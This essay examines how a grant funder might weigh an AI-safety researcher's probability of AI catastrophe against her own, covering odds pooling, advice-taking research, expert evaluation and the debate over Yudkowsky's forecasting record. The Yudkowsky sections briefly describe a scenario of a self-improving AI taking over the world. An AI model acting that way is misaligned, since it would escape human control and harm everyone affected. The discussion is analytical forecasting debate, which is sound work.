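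To combine the findings, work out how far each analyst moved. The odds went from 1:9 to 3:7, so each analyst's evidence multiplied them by about 3.86. This multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the company is going bankrupt than if it isn't. Applying both multipliers to the original odds gives

(1/9) × 3.86 × 3.86 = 1.65

and odds of 1.65 to 1 are a probability of about 62%.

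This rule comes from Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They point out that George Boole published its simplest form in 1857. In that form, one multiplies the two people's odds together. If both started from the same background estimate, one also divides by the starting odds, so as not to count the background twice:

combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / starting odds

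Combining opinions produces *synergy* when the result lies outside the range of the opinions being combined. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. She is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging the two would lower his confidence to 96.5%, which is absurd, because her answer supports his. Multiplying their odds raises it to 99.9%.

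Two doctors' opinions can be independent even if both looked at the same chart, as long as a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Similarly, friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads all see the same total, but if two of them independently get $43, the answer is probably $43.

Multiplying people's probabilities can be understood as a way to pool their evidence without seeing it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a result of this kind by Franz Dietrich, for opinions about objective chances. Suppose one person has watched ten tosses of a possibly biased coin and another has watched twenty different tosses. If both began with no idea of the bias, and each now gives a probability for each possible bias, multiplying their probabilities gives what someone who had watched all thirty tosses would believe.

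The rule depends on several assumptions, and the answer can change a lot if one of them fails.

The simplest model takes each person's odds at face value. It assumes that the chance of someone reporting a probability q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false, so a report of 75% is three times as likely if the claim is true. This assumption fits a well-calibrated person but not an overconfident one.

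The analysts must also have separate evidence. Suppose half of each analyst's movement in log-odds came from a newspaper article they had both read. That half should count only once, which makes the combined probability 46% instead of 62%. If both had relied entirely on that article and interpreted it the same way, the combined probability would be 30%, and averaging their forecasts would be correct.

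How far the funder should move also depends heavily on where she and the researcher started. If both started from 50%, his estimate hasn't changed, so it gives her no evidence and she should stay at 5%. If both started from 10%, he has found reasons to raise the estimate and she has found reasons to lower it, and combining these gives about 32%. If both started from 1%, they have both found reasons to raise it, and the result is about 84%. She would therefore learn more by asking him what he believed before he began studying the subject than by asking whether he is sure about the 50%.

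Multiplying also overshoots when the outcome depends partly on chance. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest land heads two times in three. Both people think their coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Multiplying gives 69%, which is impossible, since even a biased coin lands heads only 67% of the time. They should instead combine their opinions about which kind of coin it is and work out the chance of heads from that, which gives about 62%.

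A similar problem comes up when people interpret the same data. Suppose two meteorologists each say there is a 55% chance of rain. Both know that the data support either 60% or 40%, and each is 75% sure that 60% is correct. Their agreement should make them 90% sure of that, but it adds no new data about the weather, so the chance of rain rises only to 58%.

The funder's case looks more like the meteorologists' than the bankruptcy analysts'. She and the researcher have probably read many of the same papers and disagree about what follows from them, so a weighted average is a reasonable start. If he has also run experiments she hasn't heard of, she should ask about those and count them separately.

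Easwaran and colleagues also object that the result of averaging depends on the order in which one meets people. Someone at 30% who averages first with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends up at 60%, but meeting them in the opposite order puts her at 52.5%. Multiplying gives 63% either way. This is a good reason not to average equally with each new person, but it doesn't count against the weight formula. If the errors are unrelated and she remembers that her combined view is more accurate than her original one, she gives each new person less weight, and the order no longer matters.

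### Correcting for overconfidence

Many people give probabilities that are too extreme. A simple correction is to multiply their log-odds by a number below 1. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, so 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. It also turns 90% into 75% and 80% into 67%.

The size of the correction should be based on the forecaster's record, if there is one. If things they call 90% likely happen 75% of the time, halving the log-odds of their forecasts is about right. The correction makes the biggest practical difference at the extremes. If they give a plan a 99% chance of working, halving the log-odds lowers that to about 91%, which raises the estimated chance of failure from 1% to about 9%.

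Halving the log-odds pulls every estimate towards 50%, which makes little sense for an unusual event. The funder's 5% would become 19%, while the researcher's 50% would stay the same even if he were very overconfident. It is usually better to shrink the distance from a sensible starting point. If that is 10%, halving the distance in log-odds turns his 50% into 25% and her 5% into 7%. Averaging the corrected log-odds with weights of 0.69 and 0.31 gives about 17%, compared with 29% before the correction. The starting point is again a judgement call, and overconfidence on short-run questions may not carry over to forecasts about the fate of humanity.

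Easwaran and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment by raising a person's odds to a power. A power below 1 shrinks an opinion, and a power above 1 makes it more extreme. They notice that a power above 1 has an odd implication. If an undecided person hears someone say 80% and counts his report as two ordinary people's, she ends up at 94%, which means she treats his evidence as better than he thinks it is. That could be right for a timid forecaster, but respect for someone's expertise isn't enough to justify it.

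### Handing the question over entirely

Philosophers have a formal way of stating complete deference to an expert on some claim A:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is q) = q

If the funder learned that the researcher's probability was q, hers would be q too, whatever she had thought before. Haim Gaifman set out this principle in 1988, and Easwaran and colleagues call it the standard definition of treating someone as an expert. They describe a case that fits it well. Two people share everything they know and agree on a probability. One of them then gathers more evidence, while the other learns nothing. When the first returns with a new probability, the other should adopt it.

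Philosophers apply the same idea to things other than people. David Lewis argued that people should treat objective chance as an expert, so that anyone who knows a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads. Bas van Fraassen argued that people should treat their own future opinions as an expert's.

A problem with the principle is that it excludes people who are unsure what they believe. Suppose the funder defers to the researcher about everything, including what his own opinions are. If she learned all his probabilities, she would be certain what they were, and because her probabilities must match his, he would have to be certain too. A researcher who says "I think I'm at about 50%, but I'm not sure that's what I really believe" therefore can't count as an expert, although he sounds more trustworthy than one who has no doubts.

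In *Modest epistemology*, Dorst (2019) observes that sensible people are often unsure whether they are thinking rationally, and he looks for a principle that allows for this doubt. The core of his replacement, which he calls Trust, is that if you learn an expert's probability for a claim is *at least* some number, your own should be at least that number, even if the expert is not certain of his own opinions.

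In "Deference Done Better" (2021), Dorst and several colleagues extended the idea from probabilities to estimates of any quantity. They showed that deferring in this sense is equivalent to preferring to act on the expert's opinions instead of one's own in every possible decision. It is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate.

The funder can therefore test whether she defers completely to the researcher by imagining that she writes down what she values and lets him decide every grant that depends on AI risk. If she would happily do that, she should say 50%. If she would want to keep some of those decisions for herself, she still has to choose how much weight to give his opinion.

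### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have studied these choices in the laboratory for decades. In the usual design, a participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the gap that she closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

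If she first says 100 miles, the adviser says 200 and she settles on 130, the weight is 0.3.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of this kind and explained the results with two ideas. The first is *egocentric discounting*, which means giving other people's opinions less weight than one's own. A likely cause is that people know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. The second is that people judge an adviser's reputation as they go along, and bad advice damages a reputation more than good advice improves it.

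In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick estimated that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and their participants would have earned more by giving it more weight. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, reports similar figures in its review of the evidence. An early review by Bonaccio and Dalal found weights of 0.2 to 0.3, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found an average of 0.39.

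The meta-analysis covers 129 samples and about 17,000 people. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers the experimenters had described as good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. The difference between neutral and poor advisers could be due to chance. After controlling for these descriptions, there was no sign that the advice's actual accuracy affected how much weight people gave it. When participants knew nothing useful about the adviser, they gave advice more weight on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). There were also signs of publication bias, so the true average weight may be lower than 0.39.

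Averages like these can mislead, because many people don't combine the advice with their own estimate. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from a group in which seven people keep their own figure and three switch completely to the adviser's. Across more than 100,000 judgements in 49 such experiments, compromise was the most common response and few people adopted the advice outright, but in some of the experiments more people ignored the advice than compromised.

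The measured weight of an expert's opinion also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which 69 people each completed 32 main rounds, with advice from a human expert or an AI system. A model fitted to the rounds with one adviser gave the human expert a weight of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). The usual measure, calculated here without the rounds where the participant's and expert's estimates were already close, gave 0.44.

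None of these experiments asked about anything like AI catastrophe. But if the funder behaved like the average participant in the meta-analysis, she would give the researcher a weight of 0.39 and move from 5% to 14%. If their errors are unrelated, that would be the best weight only if his typical error were about a quarter *larger* than hers.

### What too little weight costs

*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, explains that an adviser who is at least as accurate as the person they advise deserves at least half the weight. People in the experiments usually give less, but how much accuracy they lose depends on how good the adviser is. The table gives the typical error of the final estimate in log-odds, assuming that the adviser's typical error is 1 and that the two people's errors are unrelated.

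| Her typical error | Ignoring the adviser | Weight of 0.39 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.89 |

Discounting an adviser's opinion does the most harm when he is a real expert. If he is only as accurate as the forecaster he advises, giving his opinion a weight of 0.39 captures nearly all the benefit. That weight is an average, though, and it includes people who ignore him and lose the benefit. If he is twice as accurate as she is, the same weight leaves her with an error 43% larger than necessary, and she would have done better by copying his answer.

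The table also suggests that the funder needn't worry too much about getting the weight exactly right. If she uses 0.69 and the researcher is really only her equal, her typical error is about 7% larger than it would be with the right weight. But the two weights give her forecasts of 29% and 19%, and a grant could easily depend on which she uses. The formula can't remove that uncertainty, so she should check whether her decision would change anywhere between those two forecasts.

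Instead of weighting the two estimates, the forecaster could use only the estimate of whichever person she judges more accurate. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that earlier research found averaging more accurate than choosing in most situations. If the two people's errors are unrelated, a plain average is more accurate than the expert's own figure unless the forecaster's typical error is more than 1.7 times his. So splitting the difference in log-odds is a decent fallback if she has no idea who is better. It works less well if they share many errors. For example, if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and her typical error is 1.5 times his, she would do better to adopt his figure.

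Giving advice little weight is sometimes reasonable. Averaging reliably improves accuracy only if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and real advice may be neither. A fundraiser might exaggerate a danger, or the researcher might have got his figure from an article that the funder had already taken into account. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, suggests that people are wary of advice in the laboratory because they are reasonably wary of it in everyday life, where trusting too easily can do great harm. That may explain why they discount advice, but it doesn't justify discounting it when the adviser has no reason to mislead.

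A person could also do well by accepting some advice and rejecting the rest, if she can tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out the calculation for questions with a right and a wrong answer. Suppose she is right 60% of the time and her adviser 80%, with unrelated errors. If she always follows him, she is right 80% of the time. If she follows him in 70% of the disagreements where he is right and 40% of those where he is wrong, she has some ability to spot bad advice, but she is right only 78% of the time. If she follows him in 90% of the disagreements where he is right and still only 40% of those where he is wrong, she is right 84% of the time.

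## Judging whether one expert deserves the weight

To use the weight formula, the funder has to estimate how large the researcher's errors usually are. She can't observe his errors about AI catastrophe, so she has to judge him by other evidence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked what evidence a layperson can use when two supposed experts disagree about something she can't assess herself.

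### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can check them. She can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since lawyers coach their witnesses and good debaters can sound well informed about anything. The funder could ask the researcher and a sceptic to answer each other in writing, which would remove most of the advantage of being a good talker.

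Counting the experts on each side can mislead her. Suppose a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Once she has taken the guru's opinion into account, a thousand followers add nothing. Goldman shows that the followers needn't be completely obedient for this to happen. Let X mean that one expert believes a claim H, and Y that a second expert believes it too. The strength of their combined evidence is

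P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket is the factor by which the second expert's agreement changes the odds of H. If she agrees with the first expert 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, the bracket equals 1 and her agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If she agrees with him 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds.

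Degrees and jobs are also evidence of agreement, because they show that established people in a field thought someone had mastered its methods and basic facts. This evidence is only as reliable as the field. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can build or study AI systems, but not that they can forecast the end of civilisation, which no university tests.

Outsiders can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Researchers might, for example, exaggerate their findings to outsiders because they are competing with other fields for money.

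The funder will find people with financial interests on both sides of the AI debate. People who work on AI safety depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and she is one of those donors. People who build AI have salaries and shares that depend on the work continuing. She should discount both groups' views somewhat, but doing so won't tell her which group is closer to the truth.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check these records themselves, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only specialists can answer today. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. Since the mechanic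 could have tried many things, a run of successful repairs is unlikely to be luck.

A layperson who finds that a few experts have good track records also has some reason to trust the people those experts have trained or recommended.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to this line of work, doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better-justified views when experts conflict. Goldman himself calls his conclusions mixed and notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

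### When experience produces good judgement

People can work on a subject for decades without getting better at judging it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein was known for studies of firefighters whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed.

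Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain observable signs that are reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A fire crew commander usually meets both conditions. Buildings tend to show signs of weakness before they collapse, and the commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units learned to spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. A stock picker fails the first condition, because share prices already reflect public information.

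Bad feedback can be worse than none. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

Kahneman and Klein warn against judging an expert's reliability by their confidence. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to be confident when their information is consistent, even if there is little of it and much of it is repetitive.

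They also found that experts are often good at one part of their job and poor at another, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud. Both experts and the people who consult them find it difficult to see where the skill ends.

Political forecasting is the best-studied case of experts working without good feedback. Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, followed 284 experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Each expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely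 each seemed. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on how well they distinguished events that happened from those that didn't.

The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts in the study, while WNYC's *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 predictions. The second figure is about three times the first, so it probably counts the probability for each outcome separately.

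In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted how much they could predict, had modest but real insight and did better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory and believed they could predict much more than they could. Formal statistical models beat both groups, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

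Kahneman and Klein read Tetlock's results as showing that educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They conclude that the task is impossible because history depends too much on accidents. As an example, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

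That conclusion seems a bit too strong. If foxes had some insight and statistical models had more, there must have been something to learn. Tetlock's later work also identified superforecasters, though mostly on short-run questions. Still, the evidence gives little reason to trust a political expert's intuition about what will happen in twenty years.

### The tests that long-run AI risk fails

Forecasts of AI catastrophe this century fail the feedback test completely. Nobody has a track record on the question itself, so we lack the evidence that Goldman thinks may be the best.

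It is less clear whether AI development is regular enough to forecast. Some measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily for years. But nobody knows whether anything we can observe today reliably indicates whether people could control a system much more capable than they are.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also reason explicitly. A mathematician doesn't need feedback from the world to check a proof. The researcher may have worked out his 50% step by step, and the funder can ask to see the steps. But each step probably includes a judgement that no experience has trained. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. Someone who gives each of them an 87% chance, assuming the earlier ones have already gone wrong, ends up at 50%. Someone who gives each a 55% chance ends up at 5%. Two people could therefore agree on what has to go wrong and still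 be as far apart as the researcher and the funder.

His fifteen years of work have surely made him good at something, perhaps predicting how an experiment will turn out or what AI systems will be able to do next year. She can check those predictions. If experts are usually good at some tasks in their field and not others, a good record on such questions is only modest evidence that he can predict catastrophe. A bad record would be a reason to trust him less, especially if his mistakes resemble the claim he is making now.

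### Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Yudkowsky had a record of that kind. Yudkowsky had just alarmed many readers with an essay suggesting that AI was practically certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel put the risk this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage and thought that some people were more frightened than they needed to be.

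He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and that people should read his arguments. But he claimed that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more deference than those of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. He supported this with six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He also warned that he hadn't fully read some of the material, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something.

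Two of the examples are forecasts that plainly failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. He expected people to misuse it and wanted superintelligent AI to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that later became MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI research organisation. The institute at first planned to build such an AI itself.

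Yudkowsky also seems to have believed in 2001 that his small team would create an AI more capable than people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither the AI nor the nanotechnology arrived. The institute had even started a programming language for the purpose, called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language.

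Yudkowsky was twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, but Garfinkel thinks it is still informative because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's present view. Both times, Yudkowsky expected an emerging technology to kill everyone soon, and was far more confident of this than most people. One critic compared the forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that people don't normally found an organisation and spend years of their working lives on the conclusion of a school essay. His answer seems fair, although people can learn a lot between twenty and forty-two.

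The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then improve very quickly and take over the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on how much knowledge a system contained.

Hanson once asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology. Garfinkel agrees that twenty orders of magnitude wasn't Yudkowsky's considered estimate, but thinks even ten would have needed much better arguments than Yudkowsky gave.

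One of those arguments was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very complicated. Garfinkel accepts that a short program might be enough to produce human-level intelligence, but points out that this doesn't show that the program could run on a small computer, or that insight would be harder to get than computing power.

Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky was too confident in his early arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments relied heavily on AI going very suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. Many researchers later came to doubt that assumption. Garfinkel thinks the arguments had too many gaps to support such a high number, a criticism that could hold even if the number was right.

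His fifth example is *coherence arguments*. These start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules will choose as if maximising the average value of some quantity, called utility. Yudkowsky used such arguments in 2016 to introduce the case that advanced AI would be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had objected that almost any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. An AI that sits still maximises the utility of sitting still, so the theorem alone isn't enough to predict what an AI will do. Garfinkel found this objection convincing but wasn't sure how many specialists agreed.

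Finally, Garfinkel complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel thought he mainly regretted having been slow to see the danger of AI. If so, that is a reason to trust Yudkowsky less, since someone who doesn't recognise an error is more likely to repeat it. But Garfinkel hadn't read everything Yudkowsky had written.

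### Whether original thinkers deserve extra weight

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky was one of the world's best thinkers on a very difficult topic, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original work. He argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. He thought people should defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, while correcting for his overconfidence. As evidence, he pointed out that effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade.

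Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually accurate probabilities. He later added that the first person to take a theory seriously, when everyone else dismisses it, isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have thought about the theory longest, which counts in their favour. But they may also be attached to it, or may have adopted it early only because they become certain quickly.

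This seems right about probabilities, and it also weakens Ngo's evidence. A community's change of mind is weaker evidence if many members did so out of deference to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel noted that the "dignity" essay had a big effect even though it contained no substantial new arguments.

Ngo made a better point about comparing experts' records. Some experts usually state their independent impressions, while others state their all-things-considered beliefs. The second group will look better calibrated, even if they contribute nothing of their own. Hinton, for example, has given a figure of each kind, and a critic could judge him by either. People who reward only all-things-considered figures may end up deferring to experts who are themselves deferring. Before the funder counts an old prediction against someone, she should therefore ask which kind it was.

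### Whether the numbers matter to a funder

Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities mattered much less. Shah replied that this might suit researchers, whose job is to find new ideas, but not people who have to make decisions now.

He gave the example of moving money from biosecurity to AI. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half of them. So the value of the biosecurity work changes at least 5,000-fold depending on whom you believe. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and he became less sure that Yudkowsky really held it after another commenter questioned it.

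Ngo answered that grants in a field like AI safety are so uncertain that a factor of two should rarely change a decision. He argued that the choice of whom to defer to often makes about that much difference, and illustrated this with another of Shah's examples, an imagined organisation that would fix Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind that research are right. He supposed that Yudkowsky thinks this is 90% likely, while Ngo and every other AI safety researcher think it is 10% likely.

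A funder who gives Yudkowsky no special weight would use about 0.1. Ngo's own approach would be to halve Yudkowsky's 90% for overconfidence, give the result a weight of 30%, and give the other researchers the remaining 70%:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

Deferring heavily to Yudkowsky therefore makes the organisation look only about twice as valuable. (Halving his log-odds instead of his probability would make the total about 0.3.)

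Shah thought this was a strange way to value a grant, because it leaves out how much good the grant would do if the claims were true. He compared it to judging whether treating children for worms does more good than giving poor families cash. If supporters of deworming are 70% sure they are right and a critic puts the chance at 50%, Ngo's method makes deworming look only 1.4 times as valuable to the supporters as to the critic, but their estimates of how much good it does could differ by far more.

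Shah's objection is strong when a funder has to choose between two particular grants. Ngo then explained that he wanted people to divide influence over their actions among worldviews instead of averaging probabilities. He set this out a few weeks later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and reducing one worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

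Another commenter pointed out that a factor of two can matter a great deal if a grant might do harm. Every strategy for nuclear weapons, for example, has critics who argue that it makes war more likely or worse. If the expected benefits and harms are nearly equal, a small change in the estimates can change whether the grant looks good or bad.

So Ngo's advice is sensible for someone deciding what to read or which ideas to investigate. But the funder already takes AI risk seriously and needs to know how large the risk is. If the value of an AI safety grant is proportional to the risk, raising her estimate from 5% to 50% makes the grant ten times as valuable, which is enough to change her budget.

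### What Garfinkel conceded

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that his post's central claim was not well supported. He had given two reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight, Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his early arguments, and then evidence against doing so, but he had hardly tried to show that the two sides balanced. He thought he should have either argued that they did or presented the examples simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

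He also regretted not explaining how he had picked the examples. After reading a lot of old papers and mailing lists, he had come to think that Yudkowsky's career was a series of dramatic and overconfident beliefs, and he used the cases that first came to mind. When he realised that they might be unrepresentative, he labelled them cherry-picked instead of doing a full count. He was willing to drop the example about coherence arguments after Shah and another commenter suggested a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky had meant.

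How someone picks examples of an expert's predictions matters a lot. Suppose a forecaster has made twenty predictions, each with 80% confidence. If he is well calibrated, about four will fail, and there is a 93% chance that at least two will. A critic who goes looking for two failures will therefore nearly always find them, whether the forecaster is calibrated or badly overconfident. Two failures would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence if the critic had picked the two predictions at random, because a calibrated forecaster would get both wrong only 4% of the time.

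Yudkowsky's failed forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. Garfinkel chose them because they were failures, but they were also beliefs Yudkowsky had organised his working life around, and people have few beliefs like that. Garfinkel still thought they suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, which is a reasonable reading. It supports shrinking Yudkowsky's estimates before using them, as Ngo also favoured, but it doesn't show that he deserves exactly the same weight as other informed people.

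### What AI progress has settled since

The forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI had already failed by the time Garfinkel wrote, and nothing since has changed that.

As of 2026, the basement scenario looks even less like the way AI has developed. Big companies build the leading systems, using enormous amounts of data and computing power. Several of these companies have stayed fairly close to one another in capability, and hundreds of millions of people were using their products while the products still had obvious weaknesses. Hanson was closer to the truth about computing power and data. But he also erred in the same debate by praising Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

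Progress could still become very sudden later. AI systems now do much of the programming at some of the companies that develop them. If they take over the rest of the research, they might improve themselves about as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected, although he would still have been wrong about how the world got there. So it is too early to count the whole 2008 scenario as a failed forecast.

AI progress can't show whether the arguments of the early 2010s justified a 50% chance of doom. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that those arguments were good, because someone can be right for poor reasons. The dispute about coherence arguments is similar, because it concerns what follows from a theorem. Today's leading systems learn largely from human writing and don't obviously maximise any simple quantity, but Yudkowsky's claim was about far more capable systems.

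### Predictions that others can check

Readers of Garfinkel's post had to rely on his choice of examples and his interpretation of old web pages. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing dated predictions and later grading all of them. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, comes closer to this than most writing about AI risk. It is a detailed story of how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027, with many specific predictions about the months before then.

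In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025, and it updated the grades in July. In February it estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was very roughly 65% of the pace in the story, and it found most of the other predictions on schedule. One measurable prediction was that AI systems would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best scores that summer were about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen about a year and a half late.

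The group graded its own predictions, so its results call for some caution. Many of the predictions are sentences in a story, so someone has to decide what counts as a prediction and whether a vague one came true, and people tend to be generous to themselves about both. But the headline result was unflattering, because progress had been slower than the group predicted. Anyone who doubts the grades can also compare the original text with what happened, which is much harder to do with a forecaster's casual remarks.

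A complete record can be very informative. Suppose the researcher makes twenty predictions for the coming year, each with 80% confidence, and only ten come true. That result is about 87 times as likely if his 80% predictions come true half the time as if they come true 80% of the time. The ratio would be smaller if the predictions depended on one another, as predictions about AI often do, because one unexpected slowdown could make many fail together. Even then, the complete record would be far more useful to the funder than two failures a critic picked out.

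Even an excellent record of this kind would be about the speed of AI progress, and the funder wants to know about catastrophe. She could ask the researcher which results in the next two years would raise or lower his 50% estimate, and by how much. Suppose he expects to move to 70% if certain safety methods fail and to 30% if they work. She can then check whether he predicts those results well. If he says nothing he might see in that time would change his estimate, his record won't help her much, and she will have to judge the estimate mainly by his arguments.

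## What a small panel can tell you

The funder can't check the researcher's record on AI catastrophe, so she may ask a panel of five other specialists. How much more she learns from five than from one depends mainly on how many of their mistakes they share.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with correlated errors carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, that smaller number is easy to calculate.

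Suppose n experts each have a typical error of e in log-odds, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. When we add up the n errors, each contributes a variance of e², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r·e². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

variance of the average = e²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of e²/m. The two are equal when

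m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the *effective number of experts*.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five experts give you about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred give you slightly less than two would. This is because each expert's error has a personal part and a part shared by the whole field, which might come from an assumption everyone learned in graduate school or from people copying one another. Averaging cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared part, however many experts you ask.

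The effective number goes straight into the weight formula. With a typical error of 1.5 for the funder and 1 for the researcher, and no correlation between them, his opinion earned a weight of 0.69. Five such experts with a correlation of 0.5 have an average whose variance is 1/1.67, or 0.6, so the panel earns

w = 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.6) = 0.79

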